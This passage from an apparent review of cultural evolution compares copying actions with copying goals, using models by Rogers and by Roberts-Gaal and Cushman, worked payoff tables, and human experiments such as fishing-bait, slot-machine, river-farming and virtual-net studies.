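*Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution of technology* (2022) describes the prevailing view as being that cumulative culture requires accurate copying. Some researchers doubt that it requires faithful transmission, or even copying at all. One alternative is cultural attractor theory, associated with the anthropologist Dan Sperber, which holds that learners reconstruct what they see instead of duplicating it. On this view, traditions stay stable because different people, reasoning in similar ways from rough evidence, arrive at similar results.

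Reasoning can also make copying more accurate. Suppose a learner copies each of 20 steps with an accuracy of 0.95, but understands the procedure well enough to notice and repair four errors out of five. Accuracy per step rises to 0.99, and the chance of copying the whole procedure correctly rises from 36% to 82%. The fidelity models require an accurate result, but they don't distinguish between accuracy that comes from careful imitation and accuracy that comes from good reasoning.

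Reconstruction works only if learners' expectations lead them toward the right design. In the spear example, their expectations led them away from it, so each reconstruction made the spears worse. Learners who rely on understanding may therefore preserve intuitive techniques but gradually lose counterintuitive ones.

Critics can also point to cases of improvement without very accurate copying. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2017) cites laboratory chains in which people improved on earlier work after seeing only the finished products. It concludes that teaching is probably not essential for cumulative culture to begin, but may help most with relatively advanced skills. In *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* (2024), simulated travellers found better routes over successive generations without sophisticated communication or thought,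 although the paper accepts that their "innovation" may be unlike the human kind.

Neither case shows that reasoning causes the improvement. Derex and colleagues note that solutions can improve even when people don't accurately understand why they work, as long as people selectively copy the successful ones. They also report that teaching and language make cumulative culture more likely. *Replication and emergence in cultural transmission* tries to combine the two positions. It proposes that naive learners replicate actions accurately, largely regardless of what the actions are for, and that this gives traditions their continuity.

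Much of the disagreement may come from differences in task length. If learners copy each step correctly with probability 0.95, they copy a five-step procedure without error 77% of the time, so a few learners who keep whatever works can improve it even with quite rough copying. At the same accuracy, they copy a 100-step procedure without error less than 1% of the time. Learners can work out missing steps by reasoning if they can see what each step is for, but they have to get a step with no obvious purpose from someone who copied it accurately.

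## Models that separate copying actions from copying goals

A learner who knows what a procedure is for can repair it when a step is missing and change it when it stops working. Rogers' copiers and the agents in the tournaments could not do this, because they copied only behaviour. In *Computational principles underlying the evolution of cultural learning mechanisms*, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2023) added learners who copy the demonstrator's goal, and asked how often the world has to change before these learners do better than those who copy actions.

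### Two actions and two outcomes

In Rogers' model, a behaviour leads straight to a payoff. Roberts-Gaal and Cushman put an outcome in between. Each person chooses once between two actions, and each action produces one of two outcomes. The good outcome adds *b* to the person's payoff and the bad one subtracts *b*. The state of the world determines which action produces which outcome:

| State of the world | Action 1 produces | Action 2 produces |
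|---|---|---|
| State 1 | the good outcome | the bad outcome |
| State 2 | the bad outcome | the good outcome |

The state resets with probability *u* in each generation, as in Rogers' model, but the value of the outcomes never changes. For the fisherman with two baits, this means a bait may start catching a different fish, but the nutritious fish stays nutritious.

Two of the three types of learner come from Rogers' model. These are individual learners and action copiers, who lose none of the benefit by copying. Goal copiers, the third type, look at the outcome that a random member of the previous generation got and work out which action produces it now. Working this out uses up a share *m* of the benefit. Roberts-Gaal and Cushman first ran their simulation without goal copiers and confirmed that copying became rarer as the world changed more often.

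### The parallel with reinforcement learning

The distinction between action copiers and goal copiers comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from rewards. A model-free learner keeps a running score for each action, which goes up when the action leads to a good result and down when it doesn't. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and how much each result is worth, and uses this to plan. If a familiar road closes, a model-free driver has to try other roads to learn which work, while a model-based driver can use a mental map to pick another route at once.

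Action copying is like model-free learning because the learner acquires an action without learning the reason for it. Roberts-Gaal and Cushman give the example of an apprentice who has memorised the quantities and times for baking sourdough, and who will have trouble at a higher altitude. An apprentice who knows what the loaf should be like and roughly how baking works can adjust by baking it hotter or for longer.

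The parallel is imperfect because the action copiers in this model are less flexible than most model-free learners would be. A model-free learner eventually drops an action that is no longer rewarded, because the action's score falls. The action copiers choose only once, so they can't switch.

### When to copy the action and when to copy the goal

Suppose that all the demonstrators are right, as they are when a single copier joins a population of individual learners.

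An action copier then earns *b*(1 − *u*) above the baseline on average, like a lone copier in Rogers' model.

A goal copier has seen the good outcome and can produce it in either state, so a reset makes no difference. Its only loss is the effort of working out the goal and how to reach it, so it earns *b*(1 − *m*). An individual learner earns *b*(1 − *c*).

Comparing the three payoffs gives a simple rule. A learner should copy the action if *u* is smaller than both *m* and *c*, and copy the goal if *m* is smaller than both *u* and *c*. Otherwise, it should learn individually. With *b* = 1, *m* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.4, the switch from actions to goals comes at *u* = 0.3:

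| Change rate (*u*) | Action copying | Goal copying | Individual learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

If *m* were 0.5 instead, goal copying would never be the best choice, and the learner should switch from action copying to individual learning at *u* = 0.4.

The rule extends to older information. The chance that the state has reset at least once after *t* generations is 1 − (1 − *u*)ᵗ. Suppose an old manual describes a procedure and explains its purpose, and *u* is 0.1. The chance of a reset is 27% after three generations and 34% after four. If *m* = 0.3, a reader should follow the procedure when the manual is up to three generations old, and start from the purpose when it is older.

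These results follow from the model's assumptions and haven't been observed. Those assumptions include that copying an action takes no effort, that demonstrators are right and that a good outcome stays good.

### What the simulations add

The rule covers a lone copier, so Roberts-Gaal and Cushman simulated a population of 120 in which all three types competed. In each step, one agent died at random and another reproduced, with higher-payoff agents more likely to reproduce. Newborns inherited their parent's type, apart from a 5% chance of mutation. They ran the simulation for 5,000 steps at each combination of *u*, *m* and *c*, and averaged each type's share of the population over the second half.

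With *c* = 0.4 and *m* between 0.1 and 0.3, action copiers were common when the world was stable. As *u* rose, they declined until only mutation kept them in the population. Individual learners and goal copiers both increased, and goal copiers gained more when *m* was low. The increase in goal copying surprised Roberts-Gaal and Cushman, since in earlier models a more changeable world meant less copying.

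Social learning as a whole therefore stayed common. In Rogers' model with *c* = 0.4, copiers disappear once *u* reaches 0.4. When goal copying was available at *m* = 0.3, many social learners remained at every rate of change, and at high rates nearly all of them copied goals.

The outcome depended on the costs:

| Costs | Which types prevailed |
|---|---|
| Individual learning costs almost nothing | Individual learners, at any rate of change |
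| Individual learning and goal copying both use up nearly the whole benefit | Action copiers, at any rate of change |
| Goal copying costs almost nothing, but individual learning does not | Goal copiers, at any rate of change |
| Goal copying costs more than individual learning | Action copiers in stable worlds, individual learners in changeable ones |
| Goal copying costs less than individual learning, and both costs are moderate | Action copiers in stable worlds, goal copiers and individual learners in changeable ones |

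The simulated populations changed gradually as *u* rose, with no sharp switch at *u* = *m*, partly because selection was weak. A payoff advantage of 0.1 gave an agent only about an 11% better chance of reproducing, and 5,000 steps replaced the population of 120 about 42 times. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact shares.

Roberts-Gaal and Cushman predict that societies with a more changeable history will rely more on copying goals and suggest testing this against records of past climate. Roberts-Gaal and colleagues later tested the underlying idea in a fishing game played by people.

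### Goals copied from people who were wrong

Copying goals protects a learner only from changes that happen after the demonstrator acted. Suppose a fisherman finds the bait that catches the nutritious fish, and then the baits start catching different fish. An action copier who uses the old bait now catches the less nutritious fish. A goal copier who learns from that action copier will aim for the less nutritious fish and catch it.

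In this model, all wrong goals start with action copiers, because individual learners always obtain the good outcome and goal copiers obtain whatever their demonstrator obtained. Without action copiers, goal copiers would keep passing on the right goal. Everyone could then copy goals and earn *b*(1 − *m*). This is more than individual learners earn whenever *m* is below *c*, so Rogers' paradox would disappear.

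Even a few action copiers can bring it back. If *m* = 0.3, *c* = 0.4, *u* = 0.5 and mutation keeps action copiers at 2% of a large population, goal copiers replace individual learners until only 9% of the population learns individually. By then, 5% of the goals in circulation are wrong. A right goal gains *b* and a wrong one loses it, so these errors lower the goal copiers' payoff from 0.7 to 0.6, the same as the individual learners' payoff. Roberts-Gaal and Cushman likewise conclude that copying goals works only if some people keep learning for themselves.

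The model may overestimate how much a demonstrator's mistakes mislead goal copiers, because it assumes they treat whatever the demonstrator obtained as the goal. A person watching the fisherman might see that he is disappointed with his catch, or ask him what he had hoped for. An observer who can distinguish what someone was trying to do from what happened can copy the right goal from a failed attempt.

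### Two kinds of change

A copied goal stays useful when actions start to lead to different outcomes, as when the sourdough baker moves to a higher altitude. When the outcomes change in value, for example because customers start to prefer soft white bread, the copied goal and the copied recipe both go out of date.

Roberts-Gaal and Cushman modelled only changes in how actions lead to outcomes, and they name this as an important limitation. To include the other kind, let *v* be the chance per generation that the values of the two outcomes are drawn afresh. An action copier then needs both the state and the values to have stayed the same, and earns *b*(1 − *u*)(1 − *v*). A goal copier needs only the values to have stayed the same, and earns *b*(1 − *v* − *m*). If individual learners can still find the right action for the same effort, the payoffs with *u* = 0.5, *m* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.4 are:

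| Chance that values reset (*v*) | Action copying | Goal copying | Individual learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Goal copying does better than individual learning only if *v* is less than *c* − *m*, which is 0.1 here. Goal copying can therefore work well when methods change all the time, but even fairly rare changes in what is worth having can make it a bad choice.

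This assumes that the demonstrator's goal is a generation old. A demonstrator who keeps up with changes in value can pass on a current goal. Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2025), in *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*, simulated learning from such a demonstrator in a game with three boats and three kinds of fish. Each boat usually catches one kind and sometimes another. Only one kind is valuable at a time, and the valuable kind changes now and then. The learner knows what each boat tends to catch but not which fish is valuable, and watches a mentor who always knows. Only two boats are available each day.

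A learner can work out the mentor's goal by elimination. Suppose the boats catch these fish:

| | Trout | Perch | Carp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red boat | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Blue boat | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Green boat | 20% | 0% | 80% |

If the mentor chooses the green boat over the blue one, the valuable fish can't be perch, because the blue boat would have been better for perch. If the mentor then chooses red over blue, it can't be carp either. It must be trout, unless the valuable fish has changed in the meantime.

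Suppose the mentor chooses green over blue once more, and the learner must then choose between red and green. An imitator will take the green boat, which the mentor has used most often and most recently. A goal copier will take the red one, which is four times as likely to catch a trout. The mentor used the green boat only because the red one wasn't available.

Levy and colleagues compared a goal copier with an imitator that built up a score for each boat over many observations. The goal copier's advantage was greatest when the valuable fish had a 10% to 20% chance of changing each day. The advantage was smaller when the fish hardly ever changed, because the imitator had time to learn which boats were best, and when it changed constantly, because the mentor's choice from the day before was little use to either learner. The goal copier's advantage over a simpler imitator, which only repeated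 the mentor's last choice, shrank steadily as changes became more frequent.

In the boat game the goal changed, whereas in Roberts-Gaal and Cushman's model the way to reach the goal changed. The boat game's result therefore doesn't contradict their finding that goal copiers gained on action copiers as change became more frequent. Advice to copy goals when the world is changeable should specify what is changing.

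### How much effort goal copying takes

The rule treats *m* as a fixed number, but *m* depends on the task. Acerbi, Tennie and Nunn (2010), in *Modeling imitation and emulation in constrained search spaces*, simulated learners looking for the single best of 225 combinations of two actions, each with 15 variants. Imitators could compare their actions with the demonstrator's, goal copiers could compare results, and individual learners could judge only how much they benefited.

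In one task, like tying a difficult knot, only the exact combination of actions produced any result. Imitators did best because once they got one action right, they kept it and only had to search the 15 variants of the other. Goal copiers knew what the knot should look like, but they couldn't tell from failed attempts whether they were getting closer, so they searched more or less at random.

In another task, 25 neighbouring combinations produced something that looked like the demonstrator's knot, but only one of them held. Goal copiers could find the right area and search within it, and they and the imitators both outperformed individual learners. In a third task, benefits rose smoothly towards the best combination, so individual learners found it about as quickly as the other learners did.

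Acerbi and colleagues also had learners copy one another in chains of 100. In the exact-knot task, imitators preserved the best combination when each had at least about 500 attempts. Goal copiers could not fully preserve it even with 1,000 attempts.

In terms of the rule, *m* is about as large as *c* when near misses give no feedback, so goal copying has no advantage however often the world changes. Goal copying is worth considering only if a learner can tell that it is getting closer to the result. These simulations don't test the effect of change, because the best combination stayed the same and the first demonstrator always knew it.

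Copying an action may also take effort. *Behavioral constraints and the evolution of faithful social learning* (Acerbi, Jacquet and Tennie, 2012) assumes that faithful copying takes more effort than the alternative. Under that assumption, faithful copying was likely to evolve only if there were many possible behaviours and individual learners got little useful feedback. Intermediate rates of change also favoured it. In Roberts-Gaal and Cushman's setting, if copying an action used up a share *d* of the benefit, goal copying would become better at *u* = *m* − *d*. With *m* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.1, the switch would come at 0.2 instead of 0.3. If *d* were larger than *m*, copying the goal would be better even in a world that never changed.

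This last possibility is plausible. Levy and colleagues point to evidence that people often work out what others want without trying to. They also note that other primates mainly copy goals, while only humans imitate actions in fine detail. If people imitate actions to save effort, they should copy goals more often when the stakes are higher, but in Levy and colleagues' experiment they were no more likely to do so when the stakes were ten times higher. The researchers suspect that the mentor's goal was too easy to infer for effort to matter, so the result doesn't settle how large *m* is in harder tasks.

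### Mistaken beliefs last longer than mistaken actions

In Roberts-Gaal and Cushman's model, a wrong goal does the learner no more harm than a wrong action, because each learner acts only once. Real learners reuse what they have learned. Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, simulated foragers who must tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones over hundreds of trials. Each species has between two and six features, such as the colour of its cap or whether it has spots, and a hidden rule based on these features determines which species are safe. Eating a safe mushroom adds one point to a forager's fitness, eating a poisonous one subtracts a point, and leaving it alone has no effect. The foragers have limited capacity, meaning they notice only some of the features each time.

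Taylor-Davies compared two kinds of social learner. Action copiers ate or discarded the mushroom as another forager did. Belief copiers took another forager's best guess about the mushroom as evidence about the hidden rule, then decided for themselves.

Taylor-Davies tested how each kind of social learner would do when rare by placing one social learner and one individual learner in a population of 100 individual learners and measuring how long the two lived. Both kinds of social learning helped most at intermediate capacity, because foragers who noticed very little had nothing useful to pass on and those who noticed everything could manage alone.

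But with only two or three features and low capacity, belief copiers died sooner than individual learners, while action copiers never did. This is because a wrongly copied action does harm on only one trial, whereas a wrong cue also distorts the learner's later beliefs. If another forager wrongly takes a spotted mushroom to be safe, an action copier may eat that one mushroom, but a belief copier becomes more inclined to think that spotted mushrooms are safe and may eat several before its own experience corrects it. Wrongly believing that safe mushrooms are unsafe can be even harder to correct, because foragers find out whether a mushroom was safe only by eating it. Correct cues also have lasting effects, so belief copying is worth the risk when demonstrators are reliable.

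Action copiers showed a different weakness once copying could spread. They added no information of their own, so there was less to copy as they became common, much as in Rogers' model. Belief copiers still made their own decisions and passed on their own judgements. When Taylor-Davies let capacity and ways of learning evolve together, individual learners immediately dwindled to almost none in populations that copied beliefs. Individual learners declined much more slowly in populations that copied actions, because the copiers still depended on them.

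These foragers copied beliefs about the world rather than goals, since they all wanted edible mushrooms from the start. The hidden rule stayed the same throughout each run, and receiving a belief took no more effort than seeing an action, so the simulations can't show when a changing world favours one kind of copying. They do show that demonstrators' reliability matters more when a learner will build on what it has copied.

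### Moving between actions, values and beliefs

The models so far assign each learner one way of copying for life. In *Representational Exchange in Human Social Learning* (2022), Wu, Vélez and Cushman argue that human social learning is powerful because people switch between several ways of learning from others and combine the results. People can copy an action, infer how much the demonstrator values something, or infer what the demonstrator believes and wants. Each of these takes more computation than the one before, but what the learner gains is useful in more situations.

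Suppose a neighbour always drives past the nearest supermarket to one across town. You could copy the action and shop there too. You could infer a value, that the distant shop is better in some way. Or you could try to explain the trip by what she believes and wants. If she goes because she likes fresh fish and believes only the distant shop sells it, you have no reason to follow her if you don't eat fish.

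Uchiyama, Tennie and Wu (2023), in *Model-Based Assimilation Transmits and Recombines World Models*, express this last kind of inference as a formula:

P(beliefs, wants | action) ∝ P(action | beliefs, wants) × P(beliefs, wants).

The learner favours a set of beliefs and desires more strongly the more likely it makes the trip and the more plausible it was beforehand. But many combinations fit. The neighbour may like fish, or she may wrongly believe that the nearer shop is closed. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, and the learner may pick the wrong one.

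Uchiyama and colleagues propose a less demanding way to reach the same understanding, which they call model-based assimilation. Someone who copies an action goes to places and sees results that they would otherwise miss. Through ordinary individual learning, they then use these experiences to update their own model of the world. If you followed the neighbour to the distant shop, you would discover the fish counter without thinking about her reasons for going there.

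*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation to test whether this could work. Agents searched for rewards of different sizes in a 100-square grid containing walls. They spent ten episodes alongside an expert and ten alone, and never tried to infer what the expert wanted or knew. Some tended to move towards the expert, while others gave extra value to the actions they saw the expert take. Each method had a model-free version and a model-based version, which learned a map of the grid and used it to plan.

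While the expert was present, all the social learners did better than agents learning alone. After it left, the model-free agents that had followed it did worse than model-free agents that had never had an expert. They had learned little about the grid beyond the expert's routes. The model-based followers kept improving and eventually did best. Although these agents had copied only the expert's movements, their maps were closer to the expert's than those of agents that had learned alone.

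Keßler and colleagues then swapped the values of two rewards after the expert left, the kind of change in value that neither type of copier in Roberts-Gaal and Cushman's model could handle. Scores fell at first, but all the model-based agents recovered because they kept learning from rewards and could use their maps to plan new routes. So a learner's ability to adapt depends on what it does with a copied action as well as on what it copies.

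This weakens the case for treating *m* as necessary for flexibility, because a learner that copies actions while building its own model can become flexible without first working out anyone's goal. But the walls never moved in these simulations, so the agents didn't face the kind of change that favours goal copying in Roberts-Gaal and Cushman's model. Keßler and colleagues also didn't include an agent that inferred the expert's goals, so it is unclear whether such an agent would have learned faster, or by how much.

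## Experiments and observations with people

If people behave like the learners in Roberts-Gaal and Cushman's model, they should pass on procedures when the world is stable and goals when the way to reach those goals keeps changing. Roberts-Gaal and colleagues tested this prediction with 1,093 people, who played the fishing game and left written advice for later players.

### Advice about baits and advice about fish

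The players belonged to 12 "microcultures", each with six generations of about 15 people. Each player read a message from someone in the previous generation, chose a bait 12 times and could then edit the message for the next generation. Each bait caught one kind of fish 90% of the time and the other kind 10%. These odds never changed in half of the microcultures, but in the other half the baits swapped fish between one generation and the next. The same kind of fish was always the valuable one.

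The first generation read one of two messages, one naming the best bait and the other the best fish. After that, the more often a player had picked the right bait, the more likely the researchers were to pass on that player's message. Players knew nothing about this selection or about the swaps. They saw a market price for every catch, but could not use the prices to tell which bait was right. The researchers wanted selection among messages to shape the advice, without players deliberately designing it for a changing world.

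In the final generation, the messages contained:

| Share of messages that named | Stable world | Variable world |
|---|---|---|
| a bait | 95.5% | 79.8% |
| a fish | 23.6% | 78.7% |

As predicted, players in the variable world were much more likely to mention fish. Roberts-Gaal and colleagues had also expected most of these messages to leave out baits, but four out of five named one. On a closer reading, 68% of the messages that named a bait were explaining which bait caught which fish, so that the next player could aim for the right fish, rather than recommending the bait. These explanations were no longer true when the next player read them. The researchers decided on this closer reading after seeing the result, so it is less secure than the main comparison.

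The players therefore passed on beliefs about how to get from a bait to a fish, and neither kind of copier in the model can use such beliefs. They would save the next player some work in a stable world, but in a changing one they give a goal copier a reason to start with the wrong bait.

Selection alone probably didn't produce the results. Only about half of the original messages named a bait. For selection to raise that share to 95.5% over five rounds, players who had read about a bait would have had to choose correctly about 84% more often than the others in every round. More likely, many players who received advice about a fish added a bait that had worked for them.

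The researchers had predicted that players would get better over the generations in both worlds. The odds of choosing the right bait rose by about 8.5% per generation in the stable world and about 3% in the variable world, though the smaller rise could easily be chance. The margins of error overlap heavily, so this is only weak evidence that microcultures improved faster in the stable world.

The experiment compared a world that never changed with one that changed every generation. The results support the direction of the model's prediction, but they don't show the rate of change at which people should switch from actions to goals, because the model's switching point lies between those two extremes.

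### When the goal itself changes

Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019), in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, studied what people copy when which reward is valuable changes over time. Participants saw three slot machines that paid out tokens in three colours, only one of which was worth money at any time. On two thirds of the rounds, they watched another player who knew the valuable colour and always chose the best machine available. On the rest, they played for themselves. One machine was unavailable in each round, so repeating the other player's choices and pursuing the same colour often led to different machines.

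The valuable colour changed once in some blocks of 30 rounds and five times in others. The researchers also varied how hard it was to choose the best machine for getting that colour. Some machines gave their most common colour 75% of the time, and others only 50%.

Charpentier and colleagues then fitted a goal-copying model and an action-copying model to each person's choices. The table shows the average difference between the probabilities the two models gave to people's actual choices. Positive numbers favour goal copying. The second group of 30 people repeated the experiment under a plan the researchers had published in advance.

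| Condition | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Clear machines, goal changes rarely | +0.051 | +0.050 |
| Clear machines, goal changes often | +0.059 | +0.061 |
| Unclear machines, goal changes rarely | −0.053 | −0.045 |
| Unclear machines, goal changes often | +0.007 | +0.009 |

When the machines were clear, goal copying described people better however often the goal changed. When the machines were unclear, which made the goal hard to act on, action copying described people better if the goal was fairly stable, and neither described them better if it changed often. Making the machines less clear is similar to raising *m*, the cost of goal reconstruction, and people moved towards action copying, as the model would predict.

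Charpentier and colleagues explain this by proposing that people track how confidently they can infer the other player's goal and how consistent that player's actions are, and rely more on whichever is the better guide at the time.

Levy and colleagues asked whether people also consider how much they stand to gain. They turned the slot machines into the game with three boats and a mentor, and analysed the choices of 226 people. They changed the valuable fish every six or seven days because goal copying had its greatest advantage at that rate in their simulations. Each block began with a sequence like the one in which the mentor keeps taking the green boat only because the red one isn't available. When the red boat became available, people made the goal copier's choice 62% of the time.

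Raising the stakes tenfold made no difference to this, although according to the model it should have. If the effort of inferring a goal offsets 30% of the normal benefit, it offsets only 3% of a benefit ten times as large. Levy and colleagues note that people learning alone plan more carefully when the stakes are higher, provided that planning improves their results, so their game may have been too easy to show the effect.

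Both experiments also cast doubt on part of the parallel between action copying and model-free learning. A model-free imitator would build up a score for each boat by watching the mentor many times. Levy and colleagues got a better fit by assuming instead that people mostly copied the goal and sometimes repeated the mentor's last choice. Charpentier and colleagues found the same in an additional analysis. Some of this repetition may be a lapse of attention rather than a strategy.

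### Do people copy less when the world changes?

Rogers' condition for copying to spread implies that copying should become more common as individual learning gets harder, and less common as the environment changes more often. McElreath (2005), in *Applying evolutionary models to the laboratory study of social learning*, set out to test these predictions with people who chose repeatedly between two options. The experiments varied how hard the options were to tell apart and how often their payoffs changed. Participants learned alone in the first experiment, saw one other person's choices in the second and saw several people's choices in the third. Some followed the majority and others did not, so no single copying rule could describe everyone.

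Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2011), in *The evolutionary basis of human social learning*, tested nine predictions from the theoretical literature on 255 people. In one task, participants glimpsed apples at two sites and judged which site had more. They then saw what between 4 and 12 other people had chosen, and could change their minds. People were more likely to switch to the majority's answer when they were less confident in their own. Less confident people were also more often wrong, so people tended to switch when they had most to gain. Across the experiments, people relied on others more when the task was harder and when finding out for themselves cost them money. Morgan and colleagues did not test whether people relied on others less when the world changed.

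Deffner, Kleinow and McElreath (2020), in *Dynamic social learning in temporally and spatially variable environments*, tested this and separated two ways a person's knowledge can stop being useful. In each session, two groups of four people farmed on opposite banks of a river for 100 rounds, choosing one of four crops. The best crop was different on each bank. Every five rounds, two people swapped banks and had to learn what grew well on the other side. The best crops could also change for everybody after 25, 50 and 75 rounds. Participants saw their own last harvest and could look up what others in their group had planted, but not how much those people had earned.

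People copied much more after moving than after a change that affected everyone. In the first five rounds, 53% of a newcomer's group had the best crop after a move, compared with only 31% after a general change, barely better than the 25% expected from random planting. The newcomers' neighbours had already had time to learn, whereas a general change made everyone's knowledge out of date at once. Participants who farmed alone showed no clear difference between the two situations.

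This result fits Rogers' model, which includes only changes that affect everyone. But people who know that the world is changeable don't necessarily copy less. A migrant's own knowledge is suddenly out of date too, but the neighbours' knowledge isn't, so it makes sense to copy them. The value of copying depends on how often the demonstrators' information is wrong.

People were also more inclined to follow the majority after moving. McElreath, Bell and colleagues (2008), in *Beyond existence and aiming outside the laboratory*, give a model that explains why. Suppose there are two options and a learner looks at three random demonstrators. If *q* is the share of the population with the right option, a learner who follows the majority of the three gets it right with probability

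*q* + *q*(1 − *q*)(2*q* − 1).

The last factor is positive only if more than half of the population is right. Following the majority therefore makes a good situation better and a bad one worse. A learner who can see payoffs has another possibility, which is to take the option that earned the demonstrators more on average and follow the majority only if there is a tie. If the right option pays off 75% of the time and the wrong one 25%, the chances of ending up with the right one are:

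| Share of population already right | Copy one person at random | Follow the majority of three | Compare payoffs, then follow the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 62% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 80% |

Recent payoffs reflect current conditions, so they are a useful guide even just after a change. In McElreath and colleagues' experiment, most participants appeared to combine payoffs with the majority's choice. A general change is therefore a reason to copy people's choices less, but may not be a reason to ignore their payoffs.

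### Do people copy as much as would pay?

The farmers paid little attention to one another once they had settled in. Deffner and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave to others' choices, on a scale from 0 (ignoring them) to 1 (relying on them alone). The weight was about 0.55 just after a move, halved within about five rounds and eventually fell below 0.2. It averaged 0.29 over the whole game.

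People who gave others more weight tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.35). In earlier experiments, too, copying usually helped and people did too little of it. In their 2024 review, Derex and colleagues likewise conclude that people follow majorities too little to maximise their payoffs.

In Rogers' model, copiers earn more than individual learners only while there are fewer copiers than at equilibrium. If the correlation arose because copying raised earnings, the farmers were copying less than they would at equilibrium. But they chose how much to copy, so those who copied more may also have been better at the game. The heavier copiers also earned more partly because others were testing crops for them.

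The farmers' groups would not necessarily have done better if everyone had copied more. In Nakayama and colleagues' model, agents who each do what is best for themselves copy more than is good for the group. So a person who relies too much on their own trials may earn less but help everyone else. The correlation is between individuals, so it can't show whether the groups that copied most had the highest average earnings.

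This is very different from the first computer tournament, where the best strategies learned almost entirely by copying. The two results are hard to compare directly because an agent in the tournament had to give up a turn to try something new, whereas a farmer's own harvest automatically gave new information every round. The tournament also had 100 behaviours to find, compared with the farmers' four crops.

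### Learning how much to copy

Most of the models give each learner a fixed, inherited strategy. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, suggest that people instead learn when to copy the way they learn what to eat, by noticing what has been followed by a reward.

In their model, people judge an option by adding up its features. One feature might be its colour and another the share of people who choose it. Each feature has a weight, which changes after every choice:

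new weight = old weight + learning rate × (reward received − reward expected) × size of the feature.

Suppose a learner starts with both weights at zero and a learning rate of 0.1. The learner picks a blue square that 80% of others have chosen, and gets a reward of 1. The weight on blue rises to 0.1 and the weight on other people's choices to 0.08. The next time two unfamiliar colours appear, the weight on blue doesn't help, but the learner slightly prefers the more popular one.

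In the first of six experiments, 285 people chose 50 times between two colours, one of which paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%. Half of them saw most others choose the better colour, and the rest saw most others choose the worse one. Everyone then chose between two new colours. On the first choice, 92% of those who had seen a reliable majority followed the majority, compared with 30% of those who had seen an unreliable one. The researchers got similar results with four options, and when participants saw other people's payoffs instead of their choices.

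The habit carried over to a different task, in which people estimated how many items were on a screen and could revise their answer after seeing someone else's. On a measure of how far they revised it, people who had seen a reliable majority scored 0.36 and the others scored 0.27. The effect was much smaller than in the first experiment, as one might expect when the two tasks have so little in common.

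Schultner and colleagues also simulated learners who began with no preference for copying. When the environment changed more often, they learned to give less weight to what others chose and more to what others earned. They learned to copy more when some of the options could kill them. These are familiar predictions from evolutionary models, but the simulated learners didn't inherit a strategy. Evidence that people copy less in a changing world therefore doesn't show that natural selection produced a rule for doing so.

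If people can change how much they copy within 50 choices, the mix of learners can change about as quickly as behaviour does. This is closer to Franz and Nunn's simulations than to Rogers' model. This flexibility may also help explain why people copy too little in laboratories. Participants who have learned from experience not to rely on anonymous strangers would be reluctant to copy from the first round.

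Participants in these experiments were told they were seeing other people's choices, but the choices came from computer programs. Participants found out immediately whether a choice had worked. The model doesn't cover inferring what someone wants, so it doesn't explain when people copy goals.

### Seeing the product and seeing the process

In the slot machine and boat games, the means to the goal are on the screen, but outside the laboratory, a learner who sees a finished kayak may have no idea how to build one. In about 1820, an epidemic killed the older and more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit in north-west Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears and bows but couldn't make them, and the remaining ones were buried with the dead. The group lived without them for more than 40 years.

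Derex, Godelle and Raymond (2012) recounted this case in *Social learners require process information to outperform individual learners* and tested the point with 120 people, who built virtual fishing nets over 15 attempts. Players chose a frame, laid ropes of three thicknesses and tied knots, and the computer calculated how many fish the net would catch. The score depended partly on the order of these steps, which a picture of the finished net didn't reveal. For example, a player had to tie two crossing ropes together before laying another, and lay thick ropes before thin ones.

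The players were in groups of five, with eight groups in each of three conditions. Some saw only the other players' scores, some could also see pictures of their nets, and some could watch the nets being built step by step. Players who could watch the steps caught more than players in either of the other conditions. Seeing pictures was not significantly better than seeing only scores. With so few groups, pictures may still have helped, but they clearly helped less than watching the steps.

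An earlier experiment by Caldwell and Millen found no such difference for paper planes. Derex and colleagues point out that the folds are visible in a finished paper plane, and that most of the participants had probably made one before. The two results are consistent if the difference depends on whether a learner can work backwards from the product. In the model's terms, *m* is small for a paper plane and large for the fishing net. The net experiment therefore supports copying the procedure in detail when people can't easily tell from the product how it was made. It did not test the effect of how often the world changes, because the rules for a good net stayed the same.

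Copying raised the average score but not the highest score in a group, which was about the same in all three conditions. People who watched others therefore mainly caught up with the leaders. Their nets also became more alike, and separate groups drifted towards the same design, even though it wasn't the best one available. The prizes may have discouraged risky experiments, because players earned money according to their rank in the group and their total catch. A failed net set them back, and a good one could help rivals who copied it.

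People make small copying errors even when they can see exactly what they should reproduce. The 2024 review by Derex and colleagues describes chains of people who resized a picture of a handaxe to match the previous person's. The sizes drifted apart as if each person had made an error of about 3%, roughly the smallest difference that people can see. When people modelled clay figures by hand, the corresponding errors were about 8% for experts and 15% for others. These figures can inform the fidelity models, but an error in size isn't the same as a missing step, since a handaxe that is 3% too large still cuts.

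### Lifetimes of 25 minutes

Cumulative culture is hard to test in a laboratory because participants don't have a lifetime to learn. Derex and colleagues examined this problem with 570 students, who combined simple resources into tools and used the tools to carve virtual totem poles. Each discovery could be used to make further discoveries, so players could recombine what they had learned from others. The computer recorded every successful recipe.

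Some students worked in chains of four, where each had 25 minutes and started from the previous person's record. Others worked alone for four sessions of 25 minutes on separate days, each time starting from their own record. Scores in the chains rose from one person to the next, which many researchers would count as cumulative culture. But students who worked alone did much better than the chains in the same total time.

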